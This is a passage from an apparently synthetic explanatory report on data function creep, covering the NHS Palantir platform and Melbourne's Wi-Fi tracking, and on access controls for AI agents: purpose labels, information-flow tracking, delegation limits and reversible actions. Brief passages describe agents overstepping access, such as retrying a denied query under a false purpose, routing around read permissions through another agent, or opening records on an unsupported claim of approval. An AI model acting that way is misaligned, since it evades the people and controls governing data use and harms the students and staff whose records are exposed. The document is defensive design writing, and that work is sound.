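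NHS England then said that three Palantir engineers had administrator access and that, as of 15 June, a further 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access to particular datasets and tasks. In its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, NHS England admitted the error and apologised. It corrected the assessment, updated the privacy notice and began reviewing whether it could give access to fewer of the suppliers' staff.

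NHS England accepts that the document was wrong but defends the arrangement. It says its website had always explained that authorised people from the supplier would have access for approved purposes. The three Palantir engineers keep the system running at all hours and are not allowed to use the data for their own ends. NHS England also says that engineers do not routinely look at patients' data, that it audits the logs every month, and that it checks every three months whether each outside administrator still needs access. Preet Kaur Gill, the minister responsible at the time, told MPs that the documentation error had not affected the platform's access controls (Digital Health, *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*, 2026).

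The technology journalist Stan (2026) treats the error more harshly in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*. The headline overstates what NHS England admitted, which was a mistake, not concealment. No one has shown that the engineers used patients' records for a new purpose, so the episode is not strictly function creep.

Outside reviewers depend on the impact assessment, so if it is wrong about who can see the data, they are advising on an arrangement that does not exist. In July 2026 the National Data Guardian (2026) said that her office takes no part in running the platform and so could not verify that the suppliers' access was necessary. She also said the incident showed how quickly confidence erodes when people do not know who can see their data and why.

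### The proposal to add GP records

General practitioners (GPs) hold the most continuous record of most patients' health in England. When the government set up the platform in 2023, it assured Parliament that the national version would not include GP records. In February 2026, a senior Palantir executive used WhatsApp to send the then health minister, Zubir Ahmed, a briefing note arguing for joining GP and hospital records. *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the note called the logic "unarguable" and the platform's software ideal for the task. Campbell works for Foxglove, which campaigns to remove Palantir from the NHS, but he quotes the note directly, and the Guardian also reported on the messages.

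There is a reasonable medical case for combining GP and hospital records, since a hospital doctor may need to know what a GP has prescribed and GPs may need to know what happened in hospital. Hennessy told MPs that Greater Manchester's data platform, which it built separately, already includes GP records. The 2023 assurance covered the national platform and did not rule out every local arrangement of this kind.

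The Palantir executive knew about the assurance, and warned in the note that the politics were "not straightforward". The executive advised the minister to "get ahead of and explain" the change before opponents could exploit it. Campbell sees this as private pressure on a minister to break a public promise, but it could also be ordinary advice to be open about a controversial plan. Either way, the proposal came privately from a company that could expect more work from a larger platform.

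The agreement of GP practices matters as well as that of ministers. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice is the controller of its own patients' records and decides what to share. Ali, a trainee GP, worries about a proposal to shift control of the records from clinicians to politicians. If that happened, a future government could add GP records to the platform without persuading thousands of separate practices.

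Mistrust of the platform's supplier may already be making health data less useful for purposes such as research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports that James Frith, who replaced Gill as the responsible minister, blamed mistrust of Palantir for a rise in patients opting out of data sharing, of about 60,000 in four months. The national opt-out covers uses such as research and planning, but the National Data Guardian explained in June that it did not then apply to the platform, which the NHS was using only to support care. She later removed that passage because it went beyond the subject of her statement and might have caused confusion. If her June explanation still holds, patients who opt out because of Palantir withdraw their records from research but leave them on the platform.

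### The decision to extend Palantir's contract

In November 2026 the government had an opportunity to change course. The first three years of the platform's contract end in March 2027. At the June hearing, Hennessy agreed with an MP that the contract would end then unless the government extended it, although many people called the date a "break clause". Two parliamentary committees had recommended against an extension. In *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026), the National Data Guardian took no side on the contract but asked ministers to give trust substantial weight when they assess suppliers.

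On 16 November, Frith told MPs that the government would extend the contract by two years, to March 2029. The government's reason was to protect continuity of care, according to *Palantir and the NHS* by EveryDoctor, a group of doctors and patients critical of the deal. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Stan writes that the search for a new contract should take about 18 months and will emphasise open standards, but Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in Britain.

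The concern about continuity is justified because hospitals now run daily work on the platform. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told MPs that the NHS would need to think carefully about how long any replacement would take. Hennessy thought organisations with few digital tools of their own had gained the most from the platform and were now most at risk of becoming dependent on it.

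NHS England and Palantir reply that the contract followed a competitive process and includes safeguards against dependence on one supplier. The NHS has also developed a standard way to describe its data, including details as basic as how to write a date. Hennessy praised this work and said that the NHS should own and control the standards. Common formats make it easier to switch suppliers, but also to connect other sets of records, so they do not prevent GP data from being added.

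The extension determines who will run the platform until 2029, but not which records may go on it. An institution could renew a contract several times without ever formally reconsidering the system's purposes.

### How function creep happens

In most of these cases, the institution already had what it needed to reuse the data. Melbourne recorded the location of every device on its network because it had designed its security that way. OVIC found that the university used the log for discipline because the tracking was already in place, and that it had not considered the effects on privacy in any depth. H&M's managers already had the notes, and the Royal Free had the patients' records. If Melbourne had needed to install trackers to find the protesters, someone would have had to ask for money and explain what the trackers were for.

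Vague wording then made the new use look permitted. The people who wrote the University of Melbourne's IT policy don't seem to have had a sit-in in mind, but one clause allowed the university to investigate activity "that may be contrary to University policy". In context, the clause concerned misuse of computers and the network, but read alone it covers almost anything, and the university later cited it in its defence. "Direct care" is a similarly vague purpose, and the Royal Free interpreted it broadly enough to include testing an app.

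Pressure to act quickly, or a worthwhile goal, also made the new use easier to accept. Melbourne had a closed building and thousands of disrupted students, and the Royal Free hoped to treat kidney injuries sooner. H&M's practice lasted for years without any emergency, so urgency is common in these cases but not necessary.

Weak approval allowed these new uses to go ahead. Melbourne's officials looked for a rule that would let them search the log, but did not seriously consider whether students would expect the search or whether the offence justified it. The Royal Free approved its own project based on a mistaken view of the law. At H&M, the profiles grew out of many ordinary conversations, so there was no obvious moment to ask whether the company should be keeping such notes.

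Function creep at Melbourne was both gradual and sudden. OVIC says the tracking system's function changed over many years without discussion with students and staff. The decision to search it for protesters took less than a day.

Newspapers exposed the Melbourne search, a configuration error exposed H&M's notes, and press reports alerted the National Data Guardian to the contractors' access. Internal controls uncovered none of these cases, but that does not prove that such controls usually fail. When a university's lawyer refuses to allow a search, the refusal seldom becomes news, so the public cases are mostly those in which nobody refused.

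### Which steps an AI agent would speed up

People made the decisions in all of these cases, so any account of what AI agents would change is an inference. The clearest change would be in how long a search takes. If an employee needs two hours to identify one protester from logs, photographs and video, identifying 22 students takes 44 hours, more than a working week. A university might spend that long on a sit-in that closed a building, but not on finding out who slipped away early from a compulsory lecture. An agent connected to the same records could do either search in minutes.

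When searches are easy, people are also more likely to run further ones. Suppose students occupy the library where Ana works, and a security officer asks an agent who was inside after the order to leave. The agent returns 60 names, including Ana's, because she was on shift and her phone was connected to the network. The officer then asks which of the 60 attended another protest in March. Finding out by hand would take a second investigation, but the officer only has to write one more sentence, and the agent may treat Ana's presence in the library as a reason to search her records again.

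An agent could also weaken the check that other people provide. At Melbourne, the request to search staff emails went through human resources, the director of enterprise technology and the chief information officer. They approved it, but any of them could have refused, and the director asked for more information. If an agent already has access to the email system, the person making the request may not have to ask anyone else. An unsupported claim of approval could also lead the agent to open records it does not need, as happened with three of the models Lee and colleagues tested.

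A language model would also make it faster to find a justification. Melbourne's staff spent part of a day looking through policies for a clause that would allow the search. A model given the same policies and question could suggest one in seconds, and a hurried official might accept it. The answer would depend on how the official worded the question. The model would probably quote the IT policy if asked for a clause that permits the search, but if asked what the university had told students about Wi-Fi tracking, it might find the 2016 statement, which was still on the university's website when OVIC investigated.

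Agents could also help prevent function creep, because they can record every query they make, whereas much of Melbourne's decision left no written record. If H&M's notes had been in a system that logged each time a manager opened them, an auditor might have noticed the pattern before a technical error exposed it. But a log helps only if someone independent reads it and can stop the practice.

Agents could help institutions search records faster without making regulators any faster. OVIC took 13 months from the first newspaper report to publish its findings, and the ICO ruled on the Royal Free almost two years after the trust began sharing records. If Ana's university gave an agent access to the Wi-Fi log for every misconduct case, the agent could complete hundreds of searches before a regulator ruled on the first.

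## Limiting access by role, attribute and purpose

Access control is the part of a computer system that checks each request against rules about who may read or change which records. It can refuse a search before the agent receives any data, whereas a regulator rules on a search after it has happened. Most access control depends only on who is asking and under what circumstances. Purpose-based access control also depends on the reason for the request, which makes it the closest technical counterpart to purpose limitation in law.

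### One query under four rules

Suppose an adviser asks the retention agent why Ana has stopped attending her Tuesday seminar. The agent queries a pooled student table for four fields from her row: seminar pages opened, fees owed, days of sick leave and clinic appointments.

Under role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to a job, such as adviser or payroll clerk, and everyone who holds the job gets them. Attribute-based access control grants or denies access based on facts about the user, the record and the circumstances, such as the student's department or the time of day. Administrators can also filter the results of a permitted query, using a row filter to remove whole records or a column filter to hide particular fields.

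| Control | Example of a rule | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Advisers may read the student table | All four fields, for Ana or any other student |
| Attribute | Advisers may read records from their own department during working hours | All four fields, if the adviser works in Ana's department and asks in the daytime |
| Row filter | Advisers see only the students assigned to them | All four fields for Ana, and nothing on other advisers' students |
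| Column filter | Advisers don't see sick leave or clinic appointments | Pages opened and fees owed |

Roles alone rarely give this much precision. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist who should see only heart patients' records, only between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and only from the hospital's own network. An ordinary database role can't contain such conditions, so administrators would have to create a separate role for each combination. A hospital with 20 specialties, three shifts and two locations would need 120 roles. In practice, according to the paper, administrators keep one broad role and don't enforce the other conditions. A single attribute rule can include all three conditions.

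ARCADE adds attribute rules to the MySQL and PostgreSQL databases. It applies these rules only to requests that the database's existing permissions would deny. Installing it at a university would therefore not change what advisers can read until someone also removed their old, broad permissions.

None of the four rules in the table depends on why the adviser wants the data. An adviser could look up Ana's page views to offer her tutoring or to collect evidence for a misconduct case, and would get the same fields either way.

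### Why an agent should not inherit all of its user's permissions

The easiest way to connect an agent is to let it read whatever its user may read. This is a useful minimum restriction because it stops an adviser from using the agent to open records the adviser couldn't open directly.

Staff have far broader access rights than they use on most days. Suppose an adviser may open the files of 300 students and opens ten of them each working day, or about 2,200 a year. An agent with the same rights that checks every student every night would open files 109,500 times a year, about 50 times as often. It can also read every field in each file, while the adviser usually stops after finding what they need.

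Institutions have long relied on these human limits without writing them down. An adviser has little time, may feel uncomfortable reading about a student's illness, and might have to explain to a colleague why the file is open. Permissions never had to supply this restraint, so an agent that inherits them gets broad access without it.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, argue that a request to summarise this month's records doesn't justify exporting the whole database, even if the agent has permission to export. Meta had managed access to its data warehouse through a hierarchy of teams and roles, but the rise of agents made it rethink how to combine security with productivity (Meta, 2025).

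Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, proposes that an agent's permissions should always be a strict subset of its user's, so that the user can do at least one thing the agent can't. The prototype applies this rule to actions such as sending an email, but not yet to reading. The rule also doesn't specify which permissions to remove, so removing one rarely used permission would satisfy it and leave Ana's clinic appointments visible.

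The nightly check doesn't run on behalf of any adviser, and giving the agent the head of advising's permissions would let it read about every student in the university. The university would do better to work out which records the agent needs for its job.

### Storing the purpose with the data

In *Hippocratic Databases*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) at IBM proposed building purposes into the database itself. They named the idea after the doctors' oath to keep patients' secrets. One of their ten principles is limited use, under which the database runs only queries consistent with the purposes for which the data was collected.

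In one example, an online bookseller gives each record an extra field stating its purpose, such as "purchase" or "recommendations". One table lists, for each purpose and each piece of data, which outsiders may receive it and how long the shop may keep it. A second table lists which users and programs may read it. For a purchase, the shipping program can read the customer's name and address but not the card number, and the shop deletes the purchase details after a month. The same design could have reminded Digi, the Hungarian internet provider, to delete its test database.

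Agrawal and colleagues called this a "strawman" design and pointed out a weakness. A customer may agree to marketing calls at home but not at work. If the database stores one answer per person for each purpose, a marketing query could wrongly return the work number. They suggested splitting the purpose in two, which works but makes the list of purposes longer.

### The purpose tree and the compliance rule

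Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, organised purposes into a tree, with general purposes at the top and more specific ones below. A tree for Ana's university might look like this:

- University business
  - Student support
    - Tutoring
    - Registration holds
  - Discipline
    - Exam cheating
    - Conduct at protests
  - Running the network

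The university attaches two sets of purposes to each piece of data, those it allows and those it prohibits. Each query comes with an access purpose, the reason for that particular request. The database answers the query only if both of these conditions hold:

access purpose ∈ allowed purposes and everything below them

access purpose ∉ prohibited purposes and everything above or below them

If the allowed and prohibited purposes conflict, the prohibition takes precedence. Suppose the university labels Ana's page views as allowed for student support and prohibited for discipline. A query for student support passes, and so does one for tutoring, which is a type of student support. A query for discipline fails because that purpose is outside student support and is also prohibited. A query for "university business" fails too, because it is too general to fall under student support and because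 it includes discipline.

The university may then decide that page views are good enough evidence for offering help but not for blocking registration, and so prohibit registration holds as well.

| Access purpose | Only discipline prohibited | Registration holds also prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| University business | Refused | Refused |
| Student support | Allowed | Refused |
| Tutoring | Allowed | Allowed |
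| Registration holds | Allowed | Refused |
| Discipline | Refused | Refused |
| Exam cheating | Refused | Refused |
| Running the network | Refused | Refused |

The second prohibition also blocks queries for student support in general, even though student support is still on the allowed list. An agent that asks for data "for student support" could use them for a hold. The rule blocks requests that are too vague to exclude a prohibited use, so the agent has to name a narrower purpose, such as tutoring.

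Prohibiting discipline matters if someone later widens the allowed purpose from student support to "university business", which would otherwise let disciplinary queries through. As long as student support is the only allowed purpose, the database would refuse those queries even without the prohibition. Byun and colleagues also distinguish strong labels from weak ones. If the university puts a strong prohibition on a whole category of data, nobody can override it with a more permissive label on an individual record.

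If the University of Melbourne had put such a prohibition on its Wi-Fi log, the search for protesters would have failed until someone changed the label. The chief information officer might have approved that change the same afternoon, but the university would have had to decide openly to lift a ban instead of looking for a policy clause that seemed to permit the search.

Even with the compliance rule, someone still has to apply the GDPR's compatibility test before writing the labels. A tree can also be too simple, because each purpose has only one parent. A call to a student in distress, for example, might belong under both student support and medical care. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes later models that allow several parents, and one that arranges purposes by their compatibility with each other.

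### LinkedIn's Data Guard

*Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn, the professional networking site, limits access by purpose across its data warehouses. The teams that produce data label each field by meaning, such as "employer" or "education". Other staff write policies that combine a purpose, a label and a condition. One policy makes a member's employer visible for advertising only if the member has agreed to that use.

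Software turns the policies into a separate view of each table for each purpose. A view has the same columns as the original table, but some entries are blank or missing. When a program queries the table, Data Guard sends the query to the view for that program's purpose. Advertising and job-matching programs can therefore run the same query and receive different data about the same person. Because the columns match, developers don't have to rewrite their programs.

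Data Guard can also hide part of a field. If Ana's university stored all her appointments as a list in one field, Data Guard could show an adviser her tutorials and hide her hospital visits. A column filter would have to hide or show the whole list.

The system supports more than 50 purposes and protects about 4,000 tables, which programs access more than 20,000 times a day. In case studies of some critical uses, it added an average of 13.2 per cent to processing time. Masking deeply nested data added more time, while removing whole rows sometimes saved time because later steps had less data to process. Tran and colleagues also report that product teams now need two or three days for compliance work that used to take weeks.

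LinkedIn's own engineers reported these figures, which measure overhead and scale but not how often the labels are right or whether members' data have been used only for permitted purposes. The figures counter the objection that purpose checks are too slow or complicated for a large organisation. A university has far fewer people in its records than LinkedIn's one billion members, though it also has fewer engineers to maintain the labels.

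### What thousands of individual rules cost

Data Guard applies fairly few policies to a very large number of people. A university that let students write their own rules would have to enforce a large number of policies. Shakya, Pappachan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies*, using the University of California, Irvine, where a system in daily use records which Wi-Fi access points people's devices connect to.

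In their example, a professor wants to compare students' grades with their attendance, which she estimates from the Wi-Fi log. One student, John, lets her see only his connections in the classroom between 9 and 10 a.m., and only to mark attendance. A similar rule would suit Ana, because her tutor's query would find no connection in the seminar room on Tuesday. He would learn that she was absent but not that her phone was at the hospital.

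The number of rules grows quickly. Shakya and colleagues assume that in a class of 200, 120 students accept two default rules each and 80 write four of their own, for a total of 560 rules. If students write more, the total could reach 1,200. A query about all the classes a professor teaches in a year could involve between 3,360 and 7,200 rules. These estimates are based on a study of mobile phone users rather than a count of the rules students at Irvine have written.

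The conventional method adds every rule to the query as extra conditions. A thousand rules can add 3,000 conditions, and the database may then read the whole table. Sieve, the researchers' software, first discards rules for other users or purposes. It then groups the remaining rules by a condition they share, such as the classroom's access point, so that the database can look up the relevant records directly. It also saves the rewritten conditions for later queries.

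In a simulation with 3,200 rules, the conventional method took an average of 3.07 seconds per query and Sieve took 0.46, including 0.16 for planning. A professor who runs one query at the end of term could tolerate either delay. An agent running 10,000 such queries in sequence each night would need about eight and a half hours with the conventional method and about an hour and a quarter with Sieve. If checks were slow, a university would have a reason to replace students' individual rules with a few broad ones.

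| System | Test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ARCADE | Standard database benchmark | Under 3.9 per cent less work per second on MySQL, 1.3 per cent on PostgreSQL |
| Data Guard | Selected critical uses at LinkedIn | 13.2 per cent more processing time on average |
| Sieve | Simulation with 3,200 rules | 0.46 seconds per query, against 3.07 with the conventional method |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but in all three the overhead looks manageable for a university. Deciding on the purposes and keeping the labels correct is harder.

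### False and overly broad purposes

In Byun and colleagues' model, the user states an access purpose and the system checks whether that user's role may claim it. For example, an employee in the online marketing team may claim "service updates" only if that is their assigned task and only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. But the system doesn't check whether the claim is true. A manager who may claim both student support and discipline can therefore claim student support while collecting evidence against Ana.

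An agent could make this problem worse if the language model chose the purpose. A model that was denied access for "discipline" might try again with "student support", since agents are useful partly because they try another approach after an error. The university should therefore set the purpose outside the model.

Data Guard offers a way to do this. LinkedIn's production programs log in through service accounts, and the company assigns a purpose to each account. If Ana's university gave the retention agent an account for tutoring only, no prompt could change the purpose of its queries to discipline. An agent that handled both tutoring and discipline would need two accounts, and something other than the model would have to decide which to use.

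A fixed purpose, such as "student support", can still be too broad. The compliance rule denies access for such a purpose only where the data carry a narrower prohibition. If the university allows the clinic's notes to be used for student support and prohibits no purposes, the retention agent can read all of them without breaking a rule.

*Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing* describes work from 2012 that uses a mathematical model of planning to test whether a series of actions fits the stated purpose. An agent that claimed to be arranging tutoring, then read a list of protesters and opened a disciplinary case, should fail this test, but only after it had read the list.

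Even a true and narrow purpose doesn't specify how much data the agent should take. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) observes that rules which allow or refuse access don't specify the least data needed to answer a request. A cardiologist checking whether two drugs interact doesn't need notes from the patient's psychiatrist, though the check and the notes both concern her medical care. The paper proposes software that would select the minimum for each request, but the proposal is a design sketch. In Ana's case, permission to use page views for tutoring could still give the agent every click from two years, when a weekly count would be enough.

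### When the labels are wrong

All these controls depend on correct labels, and Mouzouni's experiments show how one wrong setting can make them fail. The prototype supplies documents to AI agents in a fictional ten-person consulting firm. It fetches the documents through connectors, which are programs that each link the system to one source, and it labels every document with the roles that may read it. A separate program checks the agent's role against those labels before releasing anything.

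In the first tests, Mouzouni had not restricted each connector to its own folder, so the sales connector could fetch the personnel policies. It labelled everything it fetched as readable by sales staff. The permission checks relied on these labels, so they all passed, and an agent working for a salesperson received personnel or finance content in 38 of 47 queries.

Papers from April 2026 had reported that the prototype made no unauthorised deliveries. That claim rested on seven tests of the permission check alone, using correctly labelled documents, so the tests could not have revealed the fault. Mouzouni published a correction in November, with new results for connectors restricted to the right folders.

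The table compares these set-ups with a plain access filter, which searches all the documents, removes those outside the agent's role and keeps the best three. Of the 47 queries, 35 had a relevant document that a salesperson was allowed to see.

| Set-up | Queries that leaked personnel or finance content, of 47 | Permitted queries that found a relevant document, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Search without permission checks | 46 | 34 |
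| Permission checks, unrestricted connectors | 38 | 32 |
| Permission checks, each connector restricted to its folder | 0 | 21 |
| The same, with client profiles added to the sales source | 0 | 28 |
| Plain access filter with correct labels | 0 | 29 |

With correct labels, the plain filter kept out as much as the more elaborate system and found about as many useful documents. Mouzouni used the same list of roles to label the documents and to count the leaks, so the zero leak counts show that the labels were right but not that the software could have caught a wrong one.

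Correct labels also reduced the number of permitted queries that found a relevant document. It fell from 32 to 21 when Mouzouni restricted the connectors, mostly because the system sent some questions to the wrong source, where it had previously found the answer by accident. Staff who see an agent become less helpful after a security fix may press the university to undo it. Adding the client profiles as a properly labelled source recovered seven of the lost queries without any leak.

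The experiment used only eight invented documents, so it can't show how often connectors mislabel data in real institutions. But a university could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its "student engagement" connector has access to the whole data lake and labels everything it fetches as being for student support. The record of Ana's sick leave would then reach the retention agent under an approved purpose, and the log would show that every check had passed.

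A missing label can be as harmful as a wrong one, depending on the system's default. Sieve refuses access to any record that no rule covers, and Byun and colleagues' compliance rule likewise blocks access to data with no allowed purpose. Data Guard masks a field only if its label matches a policy, so an unlabelled sensitive field can pass through unmasked. A university that can't label everything at once would be safer refusing access by default, even though staff would complain about missing data for the first few months.

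Mouzouni recommends taking labels from the source system instead of the connector, and testing the whole path a document takes to the agent. Ana's university could run such a test by adding appointments for an invented patient to the clinic's calendar. Staff would then ask the retention agent ordinary questions and search everything it received for those appointments.

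## Limiting what an agent may combine and do

An agent that serves both the clinic and the payroll office may need to read both sets of records. Permission to read each set doesn't settle whether the agent may join them, or what it may do with the result. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that lets a physician see customer profiles and health records but forbids joining them without a consent record. Similarly, a financial firm may let an analyst read advisory data and trading data separately, but not together, because the combination could enable insider trading.

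### A rule about joins

Data Flow Control sets conditions on the provenance of each row in a query's result, meaning the input rows that produced it. If a query matches Ana's clinic record with her payroll record, the resulting row has both in its provenance. A simplified rule for her university could look like this:

```
SOURCE      Clinic, Payroll
DIMENSION   Consents
CONSTRAINT  Clinic.person = Consents.person
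            AND Consents.clinic_with_payroll = 'yes'
            AND Consents.expires > CURRENT_DATE
ON FAIL     REMOVE
```

The rule applies to any query that uses both the clinic and payroll tables. It looks up the person in a consent table that has one row per person, and removes the result if that person has no current consent. If Ben, an invented colleague of Ana's at the library, has consented and Ana has not, the rule keeps Ben's result and removes Ana's.

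| Query | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Clinic appointments only | Both people's appointments, if the agent may read the clinic table |
| Appointments joined with sick leave | Ben's row only |
| Number of library staff with clinic appointments | Nothing, because the total draws on several people |

The last result occurs because the policy language requires an ordinary field in a condition to have a single value behind each result row. A university that wanted to allow totals would have to write the rule differently.

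Storing consent as data lets one rule serve everyone, and no one has to rewrite the rule if Ana changes her mind. But the software checks only that a consent record exists. If Ana agreed because she feared losing shifts, the join would pass the check and could still be unlawful.

Silently removing rows can also mislead the agent. If it receives only Ben's row, it may conclude that Ana has no appointments, much as agents in the earlier experiments acted on the first match when the search hid the second. The alternative, KILL, cancels the whole query. The agent then learns that something went wrong, but Ben loses whatever benefit he agreed to.

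### What the check costs and what it misses

Recording the full provenance of every result can slow a query by from 20 per cent to 10,000 times. Summers and Wu's software, Passant, avoids this by rewriting each query before the database runs it. The rewritten query calculates the answer along with only the values needed to check the policy, then drops the rows that fail the check.

Summers and Wu tested one policy on five database engines (DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server), using a standard set of business queries. The average overhead was close to zero on all five. In the detailed DuckDB results, only one query took at least 10 per cent longer. That query checks only whether a matching row exists, so a database can normally stop at the first match, but Passant has to process all the matches.

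The test policy covered one table and every row passed it, so these figures don't measure the overhead of a consent lookup. In a separate experiment, naming up to eight tables in a policy did not raise the relative overhead.

A more serious limit is that each policy covers one query at a time. An agent could fetch Ana's appointments with one query and her sick leave with another, then compare them in its context. Neither query joins the tables, so the rule would never apply.

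Passant also doesn't yet support negation, recursion or windowing, which compares rows in sequence. The retention agent would often need negation, for example to find students with no approved absence. It might also use windowing to compare this week's log-ins with last week's. The university could have the source systems calculate such values in advance and give the agent the resulting columns.

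### Labels that follow the data

To control what the agent does with data after a query, the restrictions have to stay attached to the data. Information-flow control gives each value a label and calculates a label for anything derived from it:

restrictions on a result = restrictions on input 1 + restrictions on input 2 + …

The retention agent's note about Ana's Tuesdays would therefore carry the clinic's restrictions as well as the learning platform's, even if the agent filed it under "student engagement". The software could block the note from being shown to an adviser or used to choose students for a placement. If the label also recorded the note's sources, staff who corrected the clinic's calendar could find the note and correct it too.

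*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that work this way. CaMeL separates the planning of a task from the processing of retrieved data, tracks which values each result depends on, and checks them against policy at each tool call. GAAP keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which matters for an agent that runs every night.

Labels can also mark how far to trust a source, which matters because documents and messages may contain hostile instructions aimed at the agent. With such labels, the software can let the agent use a document's facts without treating its text as authorisation for an action.

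The main practical difficulty is that restrictions accumulate. The software usually can't determine which inputs influenced a sentence that a language model wrote. If the agent reads one clinic field early in a case, it is safest to assume that everything it writes afterwards contains clinic data, even a harmless reminder about a deadline. Someone with authority then has to release the reminder.

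Labels can also disappear when data leave the system. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that two widely used standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting agents to tools and Agent2Agent for connecting them to each other, have no built-in fields for labels. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) find in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that agent systems generally have no built-in way to pass on people's privacy choices, and they built eight prototypes that show how to add one. Until such additions are common, Ana's refusal may protect her in the university's database but not once an outside agent has her data.

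### Lending authority to an agent

Delegated authority is the part of a user's or institution's permissions that an agent receives for a task. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the user, service or parent agent that started it. Without a separate identity, the registrar's log might show that an adviser opened Ana's file at 3 a.m. when the nightly check actually opened it.

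The agent proves its identity with a credential, a digital pass that other systems check. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls for short-lived credentials that work only for the agent they were issued to, so a stolen copy is useless. It also requires software outside the language model to make every access decision, because a manipulated model could otherwise grant itself access.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes several kinds of delegation. Full delegation lets an agent do anything its user may do, and scoped delegation covers only some of those actions or resources. Conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, and depth-bounded delegation limits how many times the authority can pass from one agent to another. The head of advising could combine these by letting the retention agent read three fields, only during term, and pass that authority on once.

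An agent can get around its read permissions by passing work to another agent. The retention agent can't open the clinic's calendar, but it can ask the scheduling agent whether Ana is busy on Tuesdays. If the scheduling agent answers using its own permissions, the retention agent learns what it was not allowed to read. To prevent this, each hand-off must limit the receiving agent to what both agents may read. The scheduling agent then couldn't read the calendar while working for the retention agent.

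Narrowing also applies to actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example that a sub-agent asked to summarise should not inherit permission to change records. It describes narrowing at each hand-off as an intuition found in a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

Credentials already in common use do only part of this. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that they can record who acted for whom but don't necessarily reduce anyone's authority with each delegation. They also don't restrict combinations of permitted operations or account for what the agent has already done.

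The extra checking need not be slow. Wei and Xiong cite a system that verified each hand-off in about 0.22 milliseconds. But they also cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live remote servers that offer tools through MCP, which found that about 41 per cent required no authentication. The survey does not measure security in universities' internal systems, but it is a reason to be cautious about connecting an agent to outside tools.

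### Shared limits and changes of plan

A cap on the number of people an agent may affect limits the damage from a mistake, but only if all the agents working on the task share it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that two sub-agents can have the same narrow permission when only one use of it remains. If the university allows 20 holds and the retention agent gives two sub-agents a limit of 20 each, they could place holds on 40 students.

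Zhou and Zhang describe a remedy from older distributed systems. Before an agent acts, a central record checks how many uses remain and reserves one, in a single indivisible step. If the registrar's system times out, the use stays reserved until someone finds out whether the hold went through. A retry carries the same identifier as the original request, so the registrar's system can recognise a duplicate.

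The university needs a monthly cap across all runs as well as a cap on each task, because an agent can start another task. A limit of five holds per nightly run would still allow 150 holds in 30 nights.

Plans also change while agents are working. An adviser may discover that Ana has an approved absence and cancel her case after the retention agent has passed part of it to others. *xChk* (2026) describes cascading revocation, in which deleting a parent agent also revokes its descendants and their keys. This prevents new actions, but it can't recall information that someone has already received, and a request already under way will stop only if the system handling it cancels it.

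### Which actions can be undone

The simplest way to limit an agent's actions is to give it read-only access by default and add permission for each kind of change separately. The agent's freedom can then depend on how easily someone could repair a mistake. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes, shown here with invented examples.

| Class | What recovery requires | Default rule | Example |
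|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act alone | Counting the weeks in which Ana opened no pages |
| Restorable | A saved earlier version, authority to restore it, and no outsider who has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing a private draft |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Booking a tutoring room with a small cancellation fee |
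| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Blocking registration |
| Irreversible | Nothing can fully repair it | Never act alone | Telling the library manager about Ana's treatment |

An undo button can make an action look more reversible than it is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo option by its consequences instead of by the command it runs. Lifting a registration hold takes a second, but it doesn't give a student a place in a course that filled up while she was blocked.

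Undoing a change can also harm someone else. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept the colleague's work, but when both had edited the same line, it left the file alone for a person to resolve. Similarly, if a clinic's scheduling agent cancels Ana's slot and another patient takes it, restoring the old calendar would remove that patient's appointment.

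Sorting actions into classes also requires judgment. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with the draft list on only 75 of them. Some disagreements were about whether to count outsiders who might notice a change. Because the only reviewer was also an author, the result doesn't show which ratings were right, but a university would be unwise to adopt someone else's list without checking it.

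In the opinion piece *Healthcare AI Governance*, Hughes (2026), an AI product leader, argues that hospitals' access rules were built to decide who may see what, while the danger of an agent is what it could break. This is a good argument for controlling write access separately, but Hughes understates the risk of read access. Disclosure is among the hardest mistakes to repair, and an agent can disclose only what it has received.

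Staging splits a risky change into steps. A hold could start as "proposed" and become "placed" only after an adviser approves it. Data Flow Control can enforce this order inside the database. Summers and Wu ran 1,000 updates, 30 per cent of which broke a simple rule about the order of steps. Their software and the language model GPT-5.2 both blocked every invalid update and allowed every valid one, but the software was about 100 times faster.

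### Permissions and effects

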